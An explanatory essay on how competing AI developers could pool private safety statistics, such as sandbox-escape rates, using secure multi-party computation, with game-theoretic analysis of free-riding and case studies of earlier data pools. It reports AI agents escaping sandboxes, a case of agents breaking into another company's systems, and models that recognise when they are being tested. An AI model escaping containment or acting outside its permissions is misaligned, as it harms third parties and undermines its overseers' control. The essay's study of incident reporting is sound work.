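# Computing a pooled safety statistic among competing AI developers who would rather free-ride

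## The question and the tools it needs

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs while learning nothing but the output. Andrew Yao started the field in 1982. In his best-known example, millionaires find out who is richest without revealing their fortunes. AI developers, meaning the companies that train frontier AI models, could use MPC to pool safety data. Each would enter a private figure on incidents or evaluations, and all would see one pooled statistic. Cryptographers have known for decades how to hide the inputs. A separate problem, mostly one of game theory, is whether competitors would join, look hard for their own incidents, report them truthfully and see the computation through.

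Five hypothetical developers, A to E, have 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 sandbox escapes per million agent-hours. A sandbox escape is an AI agent getting out of the restricted environment its operators put it in, and an agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. All five ran their agents for the same number of hours, so the mean of their rates, 8, is also the rate for the whole group. The median is 6. Real developers hold private records of roughly this kind. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios news report, described OpenAI and Anthropic investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Ten days earlier, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) had covered a public disclosure of six, along with a new internal process at OpenAI for reporting safety issues. The two counts probably cover different things, but most of what developers know about their own incidents is clearly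 not public.

A developer that knows only its own rate can't interpret it. If other developers' rates are near 1, C's rate of 6 suggests a containment problem; if they are near 30, C either contains its agents well or fails to notice when they get out. E's safety team would also learn from the mean that its rate is two and a half times the average, which could help it argue for a larger budget. E still has strong reasons to keep its rate of 20 secret, since rivals would quote it to customers and a regulator might ask about it. A has less to fear from disclosing its rate of 2, though others might ask how thoroughly it looked for escapes.

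### Splitting a number into shares

Most of the relevant MPC uses secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces so that enough pieces recover it and fewer reveal nothing. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) proposed the standard scheme for cases where "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests must cooperate". The scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

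Suppose A wants to split its secret number, 2, among the five developers so that any two of them can recover it. Working modulo 101, A picks a random slope, say 30, and draws the line 2 + 30*x*. The shares are the line's heights at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 32, 62, 92, 21 and 51. Any two shares determine the line, and its height at *x* = 0 is the secret. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because for every candidate from 0 to 100, exactly one line passes through the known point and has that height at *x* = 0, and all those lines are equally likely. To require *k* shares instead of two, A uses a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1. The Princeton University lecture notes *Polynomials and Cryptography* (2025) stress that this secrecy holds even against someone with unlimited computing power.

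Additive sharing is simpler still, and recovering the input requires every share. Each developer splits its input into five random-looking numbers that add up to the input modulo 101. The prime modulus must be larger than any possible total. Escudero explains in *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* that taking remainders then makes no difference, so the result is an ordinary sum.

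To share its 2, A draws 17, 88, 45 and 60 at random. These add up to 210, so A sets the last share to 95, because 210 + 95 = 305 = 3 × 101 + 2. A keeps the 17 and sends the other four privately, one to each rival. The other developers do the same with their own inputs:

| Input | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Share for D | Share for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 | 17 | 88 | 45 | 60 | 95 |
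| B: 4 | 73 | 9 | 52 | 31 | 41 |
| C: 6 | 28 | 64 | 90 | 3 | 23 |
| D: 8 | 55 | 37 | 12 | 79 | 27 |
| E: 20 | 96 | 40 | 71 | 18 | 98 |
| Column total | 269 | 238 | 270 | 191 | 284 |
| Partial sum (mod 101) | 67 | 36 | 68 | 90 | 82 |

Each developer now adds up the column it holds and takes the remainder modulo 101, which needs no communication. In the release step, the developers send one another these partial sums and add them: 67 + 36 + 68 + 90 + 82 = 343 = 3 × 101 + 40. The remainder, 40, is the total, so the mean is 8. The method works because adding the 25 shares by row or by column gives the same total.

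Before the release step, B has seen only one number from A, the 88, which A drew at random without regard to its input. Even B, C, D and E together would hold only four of A's five shares and know nothing about A's input. Once the total of 40 is released, they can subtract their own inputs from it to get A's 2. No protocol that announces the sum can prevent this, because the sum itself reveals A's input to the other four. The Princeton notes give the two-person version, in which each person can always subtract their own number from the total.

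Shamir's shares can be added in the same way, so the developers could run the same computation with a threshold of three, and any three partial sums would give the total. But any three developers who colluded could also reconstruct everyone's input. A median takes more work than a sum because it requires comparing hidden numbers. Comparing them involves multiplication, which, unlike addition, requires the parties to exchange messages during the computation.

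### What the cryptography guarantees

Cryptographers define security by comparison with an imaginary trusted party who collects the inputs in private, computes the function and returns the result. Under the definition in Dodis and Rabin's *Cryptography and Game Theory*, a protocol is secure if the honest parties get the outputs they would get from the trusted party and nobody learns more than they would there. For the five developers, this means their inputs stay private, except for what the mean reveals, and the mean is correct for the numbers they submitted. The bare additive sum above does not meet this definition if someone tampers with a message. For example, E could announce 81 instead of 82 and shift the total to 39. Protocols built for malicious parties add checks that catch such changes.

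The comparison also shows what MPC cannot prevent. A developer can do anything to a secure protocol that it could do to the trusted party, including refusing to send anything or sending a false number. Halpern and Teague (2004) note in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* that MPC cannot force parties to take part or to use their true inputs.

Whether every honest party receives the result depends on how many parties misbehave. Dodis and Rabin report that, with private channels, a broadcast channel and standard cryptographic assumptions, protocols exist that deliver the output to every honest party as long as fewer than half the parties are faulty. With five developers, that means at most two. With three or four faulty, privacy and correctness still hold, but the faulty developers can learn the mean while the others get nothing. Katz, in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*,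 notes that complete fairness, where either everyone learns the result or nobody does, is in general impossible over ordinary channels once half the parties may be faulty, although protocols exist for certain functions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of MPC protocols, still lists fairness and output delivery as optional properties, so someone buying an off-the-shelf protocol would need to check whether it has them.

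In these results, an "honest" party is one that follows its instructions. Dodis and Rabin point out that the model gives no reason why it should. Expecting this of three out of five competitors is a strong assumption. If all five act purely in their own interest, the honest-majority guarantee applies only once someone has shown that following the instructions is in their interest.

### Three terms from game theory

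In game theory, every player picks the strategy that gives it the best payoff, given what it expects the others to do. This assumption replaces the division into honest and faulty parties.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dodis and Rabin illustrate it with the game of Chicken, in which each of two players either dares or backs down. If both back down, each gets 4. If one dares and the other backs down, the darer gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, each gets 0. Both backing down is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 by switching to daring. One daring while the other backs down is an equilibrium, because switching would take the darer from 5 to 4, or the other player from 1 to 0. An equilibrium need not be good for the group, since the two players get a total of 6 in this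 one but would get 8 if both backed down.

A strategy is **weakly dominated** if some other strategy never does worse than it and sometimes does better. Katz gives this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column plays C′ | Column plays D′ |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |
| Row plays D | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

C and C′ form a Nash equilibrium that gives each player 10. But D gives Row the same payoff as C if Column plays C′, and a higher one if Column plays D′, so C is weakly dominated. If Column expects Row to avoid C for this reason, Column will play D′, and both will end up with 2. Katz concedes that the case for never playing a weakly dominated strategy is less clear than the case for never playing one that always does worse. Weak dominance matters here because Halpern and Teague showed that it also applies to sending one's share in a threshold scheme with more shares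 than are needed to recover the secret, when rivals prefer to keep the secret to themselves.

A **public good** is something that no one can be excluded from using and that one party's use does not diminish. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (Desmedt and Slinko, 2019) takes this classification from the economist Paul Samuelson and gives free-to-air television as an example. Satellite television is excludable, because the broadcaster can cut off viewers who don't pay. Buried treasure is both excludable and rivalrous, because each extra person who finds it leaves less for the rest. A pooled incident rate could be like any of these. It is a public good if it is posted on a website, and closer to satellite television if it is sent only to the developers who took part. It is like buried treasure if developers care about exclusivity, meaning that each would rather its rivals did not learn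 the result.

For the public-good case, Desmedt and Slinko give each party a value for the result and a cost of taking part. Suppose the value is 10 and the cost is 3. If the computation succeeds, a participant nets 7 and a bystander gets 10. If it fails, the participant loses 3 and the bystander loses nothing. A party therefore does better by staying out, unless its participation determines whether the computation succeeds.

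### Four ways to free-ride

Let E be the free-rider and let the other four behave as asked, using additive shares, with any result made public. The damage depends on how E goes about it:

| What E does | Mean that A to D see | Mean that E can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out: does not join | 5 | 8 |
| Shirking: searches carelessly, finds 10 of its 20 incidents, enters 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Misreporting: knows of all 20, enters 0 | 4 | 8 |
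| Stopping early: enters 20, withholds its partial sum | none | 8 |

When E stays out, the others get the mean of four developers, which is too low because the worst record is missing. E adds its own 20 to their total of 20 and gets the true mean. The remedy has to change what outsiders receive or what joining is worth. For instance, the participants could keep the result to themselves, or a regulator could make joining a condition of something E wants. Better cryptography would not help, because it affects only the developers who join.

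Unlike the other cases, shirking misleads E as well. E has no 20 to add back, so it believes the same wrong mean as everyone else. That gives it some reason to search properly, but perhaps not enough to cover the cost of the search. Checking inputs is a weak defence here, because E could prove cryptographically that its input matches its incident log, which does contain ten incidents. Making the search cheaper, better rewarded or visible to an outsider would help.

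A misreporting developer has done the search, so it can correct the published result for its own lie. E sees a published total of 20, adds back the 20 incidents it left out and gets 40, while its rivals believe the mean is 4. Designers have two broad defences. They can choose a statistic for which lying could keep the liar from learning the right answer too, which is the idea behind Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz's non-cooperatively computable functions. Or they can require outside evidence, such as an auditor's signature on the input, which the protocol verifies as it runs.

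Stopping early happens entirely in the release step. E waits for the other four partial sums, 67, 36, 68 and 90, adds its own 82, learns that the total is 40 and never sends the 82. The other four partial sums add up to 59 modulo 101, but E's could be anything from 0 to 100, so the others can't rule out any total. With a threshold of three, they could finish without E if at least three of them sent their own partial sums. Other remedies make withholding risky for the developer that does it. None of these remedies corrects the inputs, so even a flawless release protocol would give everyone the misreported mean of 4.

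The cryptographic literature on self-interested parties, known as rational MPC, mostly covers the last of the four problems. Halpern and Teague assume that the parties' payoffs already make joining worthwhile, and they consider only functions for which telling the truth is already an equilibrium. Their contribution concerns whether parties will send the messages that reveal the result. According to Katz's 2008 survey, almost all the positive results up to then had adopted Halpern and Teague's payoffs, in which a party cares only about who learns the answer, and the field had not settled on a definition of rational MPC.

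Katz thought the restriction to truth-telling functions was a mistake and proposed a definition without it. Under his definition, a protocol succeeds if it reproduces an equilibrium that the parties could have reached with a trusted party. This is reasonable as cryptography, but it doesn't guarantee a true incident rate, because the equilibrium could be one in which developers lie. Desmedt and Slinko include a cost of taking part, which comes closer to the problem of developers staying out. None of these models requires a party to spend anything to discover its own input, so shirking does not arise.

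## What rival organisations have pooled so far

Employers in Boston have used MPC to measure pay gaps, and a group of large companies has used it to measure losses from cyberattacks. Earlier plans in both fields for a trusted third party to collect the data had run into trouble. Autonomous-vehicle companies, whose situation is closer to that of AI developers, rarely share crash data at all. AI developers exchange some safety information, but no group of them is publicly known to have computed a pooled statistic by MPC.

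### The Boston wage-gap study

The Boston Women's Workforce Council is a partnership between the city's mayor and local employers. Employers who join promise to look for pay gaps among their own staff and to contribute payroll data every two years. The first attempt to collect the data stalled. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that employers supported the study but feared that sharing payroll data would expose them to legal and commercial risks. The organisations that might have held the data were afraid of lawsuits too. Boston University then offered to build an MPC system. Getting from the idea to a working system took two years, partly because the team had to win over employers wary of an unfamiliar technique.

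Each employer supplies data on the gender, race or ethnicity, job category, tenure, salary and performance pay of its full-time staff, but nobody else sees its figures. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains the method. An employer adds a huge random number, or mask, to each of its pay totals. It sends the disguised total to the University's server and the mask to a separate organisation, which tells the University only the sum of all the employers' masks. The University subtracts this from the sum of the disguised totals to get the true total for all employers.

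If the five AI developers from the earlier example used this method, they might draw masks of 517, 288, 904, 131 and 660. The server would receive 519, 292, 910, 139 and 680, which add up to 2,540. The other organisation would report that the masks add up to 2,500, and subtracting this from 2,540 gives the true total of 40. Real masks would be far larger, so that a disguised figure gave no hint of the true one. This is additive secret sharing with two shares per input, held by two outside organisations instead of the participants.

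Himmelsbach and colleagues acknowledge that the University and the Council could in theory recover any employer's figures by combining what they hold. They argue that neither would, because both depend on their reputations and collusion would expose both to legal liability. The protocol is also semi-honest, meaning that it protects the inputs only from parties who follow its instructions while trying to learn what they can. In return, it is easy to explain, which Himmelsbach and colleagues consider a major reason business leaders trusted it.

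The first computation covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) used the records of 165,475 employees at 103 organisations and put the gap at 21 cents, down from 30 in 2021. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 12 cents by 2025, based on 125,000 records from 101 organisations. The gap between white employees and employees of colour grew from 27 to 31 cents over the same two years.

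The Council publishes these averages. It also tells each contributing employer, but not outsiders, where that employer ranks among the participants, without naming the others. To protect confidentiality, the Council reports on an industry only if at least eight companies in it took part, so a pool of five AI developers would be too small. Five industries met the minimum in 2023.

Neither the Council nor the University can check an employer's entries, because neither can see them. Comparing its data with government surveys, in which employees state their own income, the Council states that its use of documents such as paychecks removes concerns about misreporting. That is fair as a comparison, but an employer with accurate payroll records can still enter different figures. Employers can resubmit during the two weeks or so that a session stays open, but this corrects only the mistakes they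 notice themselves.

### SCRAM and the cost of cyberattacks

Companies have similar reasons to keep quiet about what a cyberattack cost them and which defence failed. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* describes how companies used to pool such figures by giving them to a third party to aggregate. Many refused, because attackers could break into the third party's systems or its staff could disclose the data by accident. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a platform called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) so that companies could pool the data without showing it to a third party.

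*SCRAM* (2020), by Vaikuntanathan, Weitzner, Zhang and several colleagues, reported on six companies and 49 security incidents. Security Magazine's *MIT launches SCRAM, a tool to help enterprise security prioritize investments* (2020) gives seven companies and 50 incidents, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The companies entered data on their security controls, their losses from attacks over two years and the defensive failures behind those losses.

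SCRAM relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each company encrypts its data and sends them to the platform. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments* explains that, after the calculation, each company uses its own secret key to help unlock the answer and nothing else. Every company must therefore take part in releasing the answer, whereas a Boston employer has nothing left to do once it has submitted its data.

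The three most costly kinds of failure each accounted for losses of more than $1 million, according to MIT's *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. All the companies reported that they blocked unauthorised ports (numbered channels through which a computer accepts network traffic), yet attacks through those ports caused heavy losses. Vumetric's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* (2020) concludes that the defences had holes or that companies were neglecting them. This finding bears directly on self-reported safety data, because a survey of controls alone would have shown that 100 per cent of the companies blocked these ports. The problem came to light because the companies also reported their losses.

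Nobody at MIT could read the inputs, so nobody there could have checked them against a company's logs. The researchers published the results, so everyone got them, whether or not they had participated.

### Why autonomous-vehicle companies keep their crash data

Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, asked why the autonomous-vehicle industry shares so little safety data when sharing could prevent deaths. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people who worked on such data, each at a different organisation, by video for 50 to 90 minutes, then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes. They recruited through professional networks because companies' secrecy made open recruitment difficult. They warn that this may have favoured people who were unusually willing to talk, and that the views are Western. With only twelve interviews, the study can identify reasons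 for not sharing but cannot show how common each reason is.

All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One complained that the many autonomous cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". The interviewees also thought companies could overcome the obstacles most often cited in earlier research, such as privacy law and the volume of data. Most already blurred faces in their footage, and one worked for a company developing hardware to speed up homomorphic encryption. Sandhaus and colleagues call these obstacles pretexts.

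They found two more serious barriers. One is that crash data reveal how a company works, including which events it considers dangerous, how it builds its machine-learning systems, where those systems fail and who might be liable. One team had learned to search its recordings for a person lying on the ground, because that often meant a vehicle had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. A rival with access to the labelled data could learn to do the same. The other is that companies see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and spend heavily on it. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label data.

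MPC would remove most of the first barrier to pooling a crash rate, since an average doesn't reveal a company's sensors or labelling scheme, but it wouldn't change a company's wish to stay ahead. The rate would also be much less useful to the participants than the data behind it, because a company can train a vehicle on recordings of near-crashes but not on a single number. Sandhaus and colleagues make a similar complaint about official US crash reports, which provide at most figures such as crashes per mile, with little information about causes. A pooled rate of sandbox escapes could likewise show developer C whether its rate of 6 was unusual, but not how to reduce it.

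Their proposals mostly try to separate safety knowledge from commercial secrets. Companies could describe an accident without handing over raw video, or contribute to a shared set of simulated tests. Governments could require companies to share essential safety knowledge while letting them keep design insights, and could help pay to prepare the data. Universities could act as intermediaries, which several interviewees preferred to dealing with rivals because it would bring a better reputation and less exposure to competitors. Boston University and MIT played a similar role in the two successful pools.

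*Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025) also reports an idea from Qian Yang, who co-wrote the study. A government agency could run a virtual city as a testing ground, and companies would want to add scenarios that their own cars had probably passed. This might well get companies to contribute, but they would have less reason to add the situations their cars still failed, which are the ones an incident rate is meant to count.

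### What AI developers share in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share certain safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories:

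- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as information about people trying to gain access to a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, and the Forum set up the arrangement to comply with competition law.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum plans to bring in other AI companies. The Forum doesn't publish how much each member has contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether some mostly take. Many of the update's examples concern attackers, whom all the members face. A company loses less by telling its rivals about a new jailbreak than by telling them how often its own agents escape.

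The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes information sharing, which is voluntary and mutual, from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority. It warns that companies will share less if taking part triggers a duty to report. A pooled incident rate would mix the two, because companies would voluntarily share information about incidents. Designers of such a pool should find out early whether compiling data for it could create a legal duty to report what the data contains.

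Another proposal would collect companies' reports of their own incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (August 2026) introduced a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, citing NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a precedent. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the draft. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would notify customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours and report an incident to the exchange within four business days. They would publish a preliminary report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. The alliance behind the draft has more than 100 member organisations, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them at the time of Cybersecurity Dive's report.

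In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch by early 2027 a standards body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its model is FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Common standards for incidents would help a pooled statistic, because companies that count different things can't usefully average their counts. Neither report explains how the body would enforce its standards.

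California and the European Union already require AI developers to report incidents, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, found large gaps in the rules. In its main example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

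GovAI makes seven recommendations. They include covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, specifying which data developers must keep, and testing safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The others concern independent investigations, better ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible, and plans to fix failures and share the lessons. A regulator that received comparable reports from every developer could compute the average itself, without MPC, but current rules in California and the EU fall far short of providing such reports.

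Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that after eight years this has not happened as hoped. He blames legal liability above all. A company that writes a careful account of how its system caused harm may have to give that account to people suing it.

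None of the published descriptions of these channels mentions MPC or a pooled incident rate. Under the proposed exchange, companies would instead report to a central body and trust it with their data.

### Where free-riding appeared

MPC removed Boston employers' stated objection to contributing, but only about half of those who had signed up, or fewer, supplied data. In 2023 the Council had more than 250 signatories who had committed to the study, and 103 organisations supplied data. Boston University's *The BWWC Effective Practices Conference* reports more than 200 signatories for 2025, when 101 organisations took part. In Boston University's *The BWWC Finds a 30% Decline* (2023), Kim Borman, the Council's executive director, credits the secure software for employers' willingness to contribute. She is probably right, since the study had stalled without it.

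The absences may also have affected the results. Eight healthcare companies supplied half the employee records in 2023, so the average could move a good deal if one or two large ones dropped out, even if nobody's pay changed. The Boston Women's Workforce Council cautions that participants vary and that only high-level comparisons between years are possible. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of records fell by about 40,000 while the gap shrank from 21 cents to 12. Researchers at Boston University point to more women in senior jobs and a fall in men's pay, but a change in who took part could have produced some of both. An absence would have a larger effect among five AI developers, as when E's absence lowered the mean from 8 to 5.

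Vumetric reported that many of the companies SCRAM's researchers approached wanted to see the results of the first computation before contributing. Some may have wanted proof that the system worked, but because the researchers published the results, a company could also wait and read them without taking any risk. Desmedt and Slinko's model predicts that parties will treat a public good this way. Boston's private rankings give employers a reason not to wait. Massachusetts has gone further with a law that makes employers with 100 or more staff submit wage data, and the state chose Boston University's MPC system to process the data and protect it cryptographically.

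Shirking was a smaller problem in Boston, because employers have to know what they pay their staff. The data also mirror what federal rules already require employers to report, according to the Council. SCRAM's companies had more to find out, and their answers about ports suggest that some had not looked hard enough. Autonomous-vehicle companies have to search huge amounts of data for dangerous events, and one interviewee had no easy way to find the 20 situations in which a vehicle struggled most. AI developers looking for sandbox escapes face a similar search. The legal risk that McGregor describes also gives them a reason not to look, since a developer that never finds an incident has no record of it to hand over in court. Deadlines like those of the proposed exchange don't remove that reason, because they apply only to incidents that a company has found.

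Both successful pools relied on participants to report truthfully. That may have been reasonable in Boston, where most of the hundred employers had little influence on the average and an employer that entered false figures would have received a meaningless rank. In the example of the five developers, E's 20 escapes make up half the total of 40, so E has much more to gain by entering 0 than a typical Boston employer had by lying. A pool of AI developers would probably need some outside evidence that its inputs are true, perhaps from embedded evaluators or secure enclaves.

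Boston employers can't stop early, because once they have submitted their data they have no message left to withhold. They trust the University, which learns the result first, to compute it correctly and pass it on. In SCRAM, any company could have blocked the result by refusing to use its key. If the companies sent their contributions only to MIT's server, a company that refused would not have learned the result either. If they sent them to one another, the last to respond could have stopped early and learned the result alone, as E did in the earlier example.

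## Defining the statistic and each developer's payoffs

Before choosing a protocol, the developers have to agree on exactly what they are computing. Two developers with equally safe agents could enter very different figures because they define incidents or measure agent-hours differently, or because one monitors its agents more closely. In MPC nobody sees the individual figures, so nobody can question an odd one as they would in an ordinary survey, and the developers have to settle these questions in advance. The choice of statistic also affects who gains from knowing it, and so how each developer is likely to free-ride.

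### What to count and what to divide by

Suppose an agent gets out of its sandbox once and contacts 50 outside servers before anyone stops it. One developer might log one incident and another 50. They might also disagree about whether to count attempts that the sandbox blocked, or an agent that left through a connection its operators had opened by mistake. The developers could test a written definition by classifying the same invented incidents and comparing their answers, without revealing anything about their own logs. Borrowing a legal definition might not help. California's threshold for mandatory reports, for example, would have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face.

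Severity is harder to handle because, if a minor escape counts as 1 and a serious one as 10, ten minor escapes add the same amount to the total as one serious one. Counting serious escapes separately avoids this, but there may be so few that their total reveals which developers had them.

The developers also need a common measure of exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was for incidents. Agent-hours are convenient but treat fast and slow agents alike. Suppose A's agents take 100 actions an hour and B's take 400. A's 2 escapes per million hours are then 2 per 100 million actions, while B's 4 per million hours are 1 per 100 million actions. B's escape rate is therefore twice A's per hour but half A's per action. Some hours are also riskier than others. A developer that spends many hours trying to provoke escapes in tests will record more of them than one whose agents mostly do office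 work, so the pool should probably keep test hours separate.

In the running example, all five developers had equal hours. When hours are unequal, the mean of the developers' rates can be far from the pooled rate for the whole group. If one developer has 10 incidents in 1 million hours and another has 10 in 9 million, their rates are 10 and 1.11 per million, and the mean is 5.56 per million. Together they had 20 incidents in 10 million hours, so the pooled rate is 2 per million. A developer would want the mean to compare itself with a typical rival, while a regulator asking how often agents escape would want the pooled rate.

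The two figures also differ in which developer can distort them most. If the smaller developer claims twice its real hours, the mean falls from 5.56 to 3.06, but the pooled rate falls only from 2 to 1.82. If the larger one does the same, the mean falls only to 5.28, but the pooled rate falls to 1.05. A pooled rate therefore requires a check on hours as well as incidents, especially for the largest developer. It also requires two secret sums instead of one. The division must then happen inside the computation, or both totals must be released, which reveals more than their ratio.

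### Incidents that nobody noticed

A developer can report only the incidents it detects. If its true incident rate is 20 and it detects a quarter of its incidents, it reports 5. A rival with a true rate of 10 that detects every incident reports 10, so it looks twice as dangerous even though its true rate is half as high. A developer can also look worse over time while becoming safer. If its true rate falls from 20 to 12 while the share of incidents it detects rises from a quarter to a half, its reported rate rises from 5 to 6.

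The running example's rates of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 could come entirely from differences in detection. Five developers that all had a true rate of 20, but detected 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 per cent of their incidents, would report these figures. Only E's figure would then be accurate, and its safety team would be wrong to conclude from the mean of 8 that it was doing worse than its rivals.

A developer can partly correct for undetected escapes by estimating its detection rate. Staff could stage 40 escapes without warning the monitoring team. If the team caught 10, the developer would divide its reported 5 by 0.25 and enter 20. With only 40 trials, sampling error in the detection rate alone leaves a range of about 12 to 35. Staged escapes may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the corrected figure too low. And since a developer chooses how much to spend on detection, it can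 keep its reported rate down by spending less.

Developers can avoid the detection problem by pooling the results of a fixed test, because everyone knows how many questions the test contained. OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing such a measure in late 2026.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token (a piece of text) a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower loss means better prediction. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

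In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Each developer could promise not to go below an agreed loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone. Perplexity measures capability, so it wouldn't replace an incident rate, but a safety pool could use it to judge how close the industry was to a limit. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures at the same time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

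Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). They run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The average of 0.237 and 0.761, which is 0.499, is meaningless. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

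Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this part of the problem. To address the rest, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every company's models. That party would have to keep the text away from the developers so they can't train on it.

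Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to basing a limit on it. The first is that it misses whatever a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. 机器之心 gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
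|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by training towards a slightly different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, whereas a developer that wanted a worse capability score would have to ship a worse product or lie. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to retrain models briefly to bring out hidden abilities. But they concede that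 it may be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company could have ordinary reasons to change its training objective.

This matters for MPC because a developer that degrades its loss in this way still enters the true result of the agreed test. A proof that it ran the test correctly would therefore not reveal the degradation.

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. In automated alignment audits of four recent Claude models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure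 of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also want more than a perplexity limit, but would welcome one as a start if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

The way a developer might be tempted to distort a figure depends on how the figure is used. It wants its incident rate to look low. Under a perplexity limit, it would want its loss to look high, though it might want the loss to look low to investors. Designers therefore have to write down what each developer wants before they can predict how it will behave.

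### Four motives

McGrew, Porter and Shoham, in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, consider parties who send their inputs to a trusted centre. Each party may have four motives:

- **correctness**: it wants to know the true result
- **exclusivity**: it wants the others not to know it
- **privacy**: it wants the others not to learn its input
- **voyeurism**: it wants to learn the others' inputs

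Pachocki wrote in the post that publishing OpenAI's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. In the terms used here, the concern is a wish for privacy because it was about OpenAI's own figures, although rivals can also use that knowledge against OpenAI.

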